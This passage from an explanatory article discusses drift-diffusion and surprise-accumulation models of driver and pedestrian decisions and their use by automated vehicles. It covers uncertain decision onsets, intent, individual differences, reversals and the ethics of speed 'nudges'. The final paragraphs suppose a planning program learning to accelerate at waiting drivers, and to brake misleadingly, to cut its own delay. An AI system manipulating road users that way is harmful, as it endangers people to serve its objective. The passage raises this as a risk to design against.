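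In both kinds of model, response time depends on how fast evidence builds up. Their parameters are not interchangeable, because one kind accumulates surprise and the other compares a gap with a critical value. Waymo expects that ReD can be extended to ordinary interactions. The collision avoidance model assumes that the other vehicle does not respond to the driver, but *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues) extends an earlier version of the approach to two road users who interact.

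### Whether and when a decision has started

The predictions in the table depend on knowing when the driver first saw the automated vehicle. On the road, unlike in the experiments, that moment is often unclear, and the driver may be looking elsewhere when the vehicle comes into view. If the automated vehicle assumes that the decision began a second ago, but the driver looked up only half a second ago, it will estimate a 5% chance that the driver will go, when the correct start time would give 15%.

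Bontje and colleagues warn that how researchers define the start of a decision can also change what they conclude about the decision process. One approach they describe places the decision model inside a larger model that takes in evidence continuously. An automated vehicle could also consider several possible starting times and update their probabilities as it watches the driver. Even a clear view of the driver's head would not show when the decision started, because someone can look towards a vehicle without judging the gap.

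The models also assume that the person already wants to cross, turn or overtake, as Mohammad and colleagues acknowledge. In the experiments, the instructions or a slow truck gave participants a reason to do so. On real roads, some drivers are content to stay behind a truck, and some people at the kerb are waiting for a bus. If only half of the people at the kerb want to cross, a model that assumes they all do will initially predict twice as many crossings as it should. An indicator light usually shows that a driver wants to turn left, but pedestrians have no equivalent signal.

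Differences between people especially affect predictions of timing. Mohammad and colleagues report that an earlier left-turn model predicted the probability of going almost as well as a predictor given the observed probabilities, but its accuracy in predicting response times varied substantially between drivers. An automated vehicle that meets a stranger for a few seconds cannot fit a model to that person. It could start with the range of parameter values found across many drivers and narrow it as it observes the person, but most published models were fitted to pooled data and do not provide such a range.

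### Changes of mind

The left-turn and overtaking models stop at the first decision, so 2% of simulated left-turning drivers still waited during the strongest slowing nudge. When that braking ends, the vehicle is 64 m away and travelling at 2.5 m/s, so it would take almost 26 seconds to arrive. The drift is then about 10.6, so if evidence kept accumulating, a driver who had decided to wait would reach the boundary for going in about a quarter of a second.

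Letting the accumulation continue would not be enough, because noise could move simulated drivers back and forth between the boundaries. Modellers also need to know how much new evidence it takes to reverse a decision, and the existing data provide little information about this. Up to 15% of "go" trials in the first left-turn experiment may have included a reversal, and the overtaking data include only final outcomes. Mohammad and colleagues note that researchers have studied what makes drivers abandon an overtaking manoeuvre, but not what makes them accept a gap they had first rejected.

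Even if these reversals are uncommon, they matter to an automated vehicle. A driver who starts to turn and then stops may block the vehicle's lane, and one who first decided to wait may pull out when little room is left. The vehicle has to keep updating its prediction until the person is out of its path. The collision avoidance model of Schumann and colleagues is more flexible because its simulated driver can change plans several times in one conflict. A similar model might work for gap acceptance, but it would need data on hesitant starts, released pedals and drivers who pull back into their lane.

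### Whether a vehicle should influence people by slowing down

An automated vehicle that can predict how people respond to its movements can also use those movements to influence them. Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues tested such nudges, and other researchers have proposed that planning programs should weigh courtesy as well as the vehicle's progress. If automated vehicles become common, even small choices about how they influence people will affect many road users, for better or worse.

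Besides being ambiguous, a brief slowing only partly meets Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge in behavioural economics, which requires that it be easy and cheap to avoid. A driver can safely ignore the slowing by waiting, but acting on it may be dangerous because the vehicle could speed up again while the driver is turning.

The vehicle could avoid misleading the driver by staying at the lower speed after braking. In the nudge experiment, a vehicle that started 5.5 seconds away, braked for one second and then kept its lower speed would have arrived 1.8 seconds later than at constant speed. With the nudge, the delay was only about a quarter of a second. Most of the nudge's advantage to the vehicle therefore comes from speeding up again, which removes time that the braking appeared to give the driver.

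A planning program could also learn to use the model against other road users. Drivers were less likely to turn when the vehicle sped up for two seconds, so a program designed only to reduce its vehicle's delay could learn to accelerate towards waiting drivers to keep them from turning. A more accurate model would make this tactic more effective. Developers would have to rule it out explicitly. They should also let a vehicle slow down for a waiting person only if it would let that person go first.
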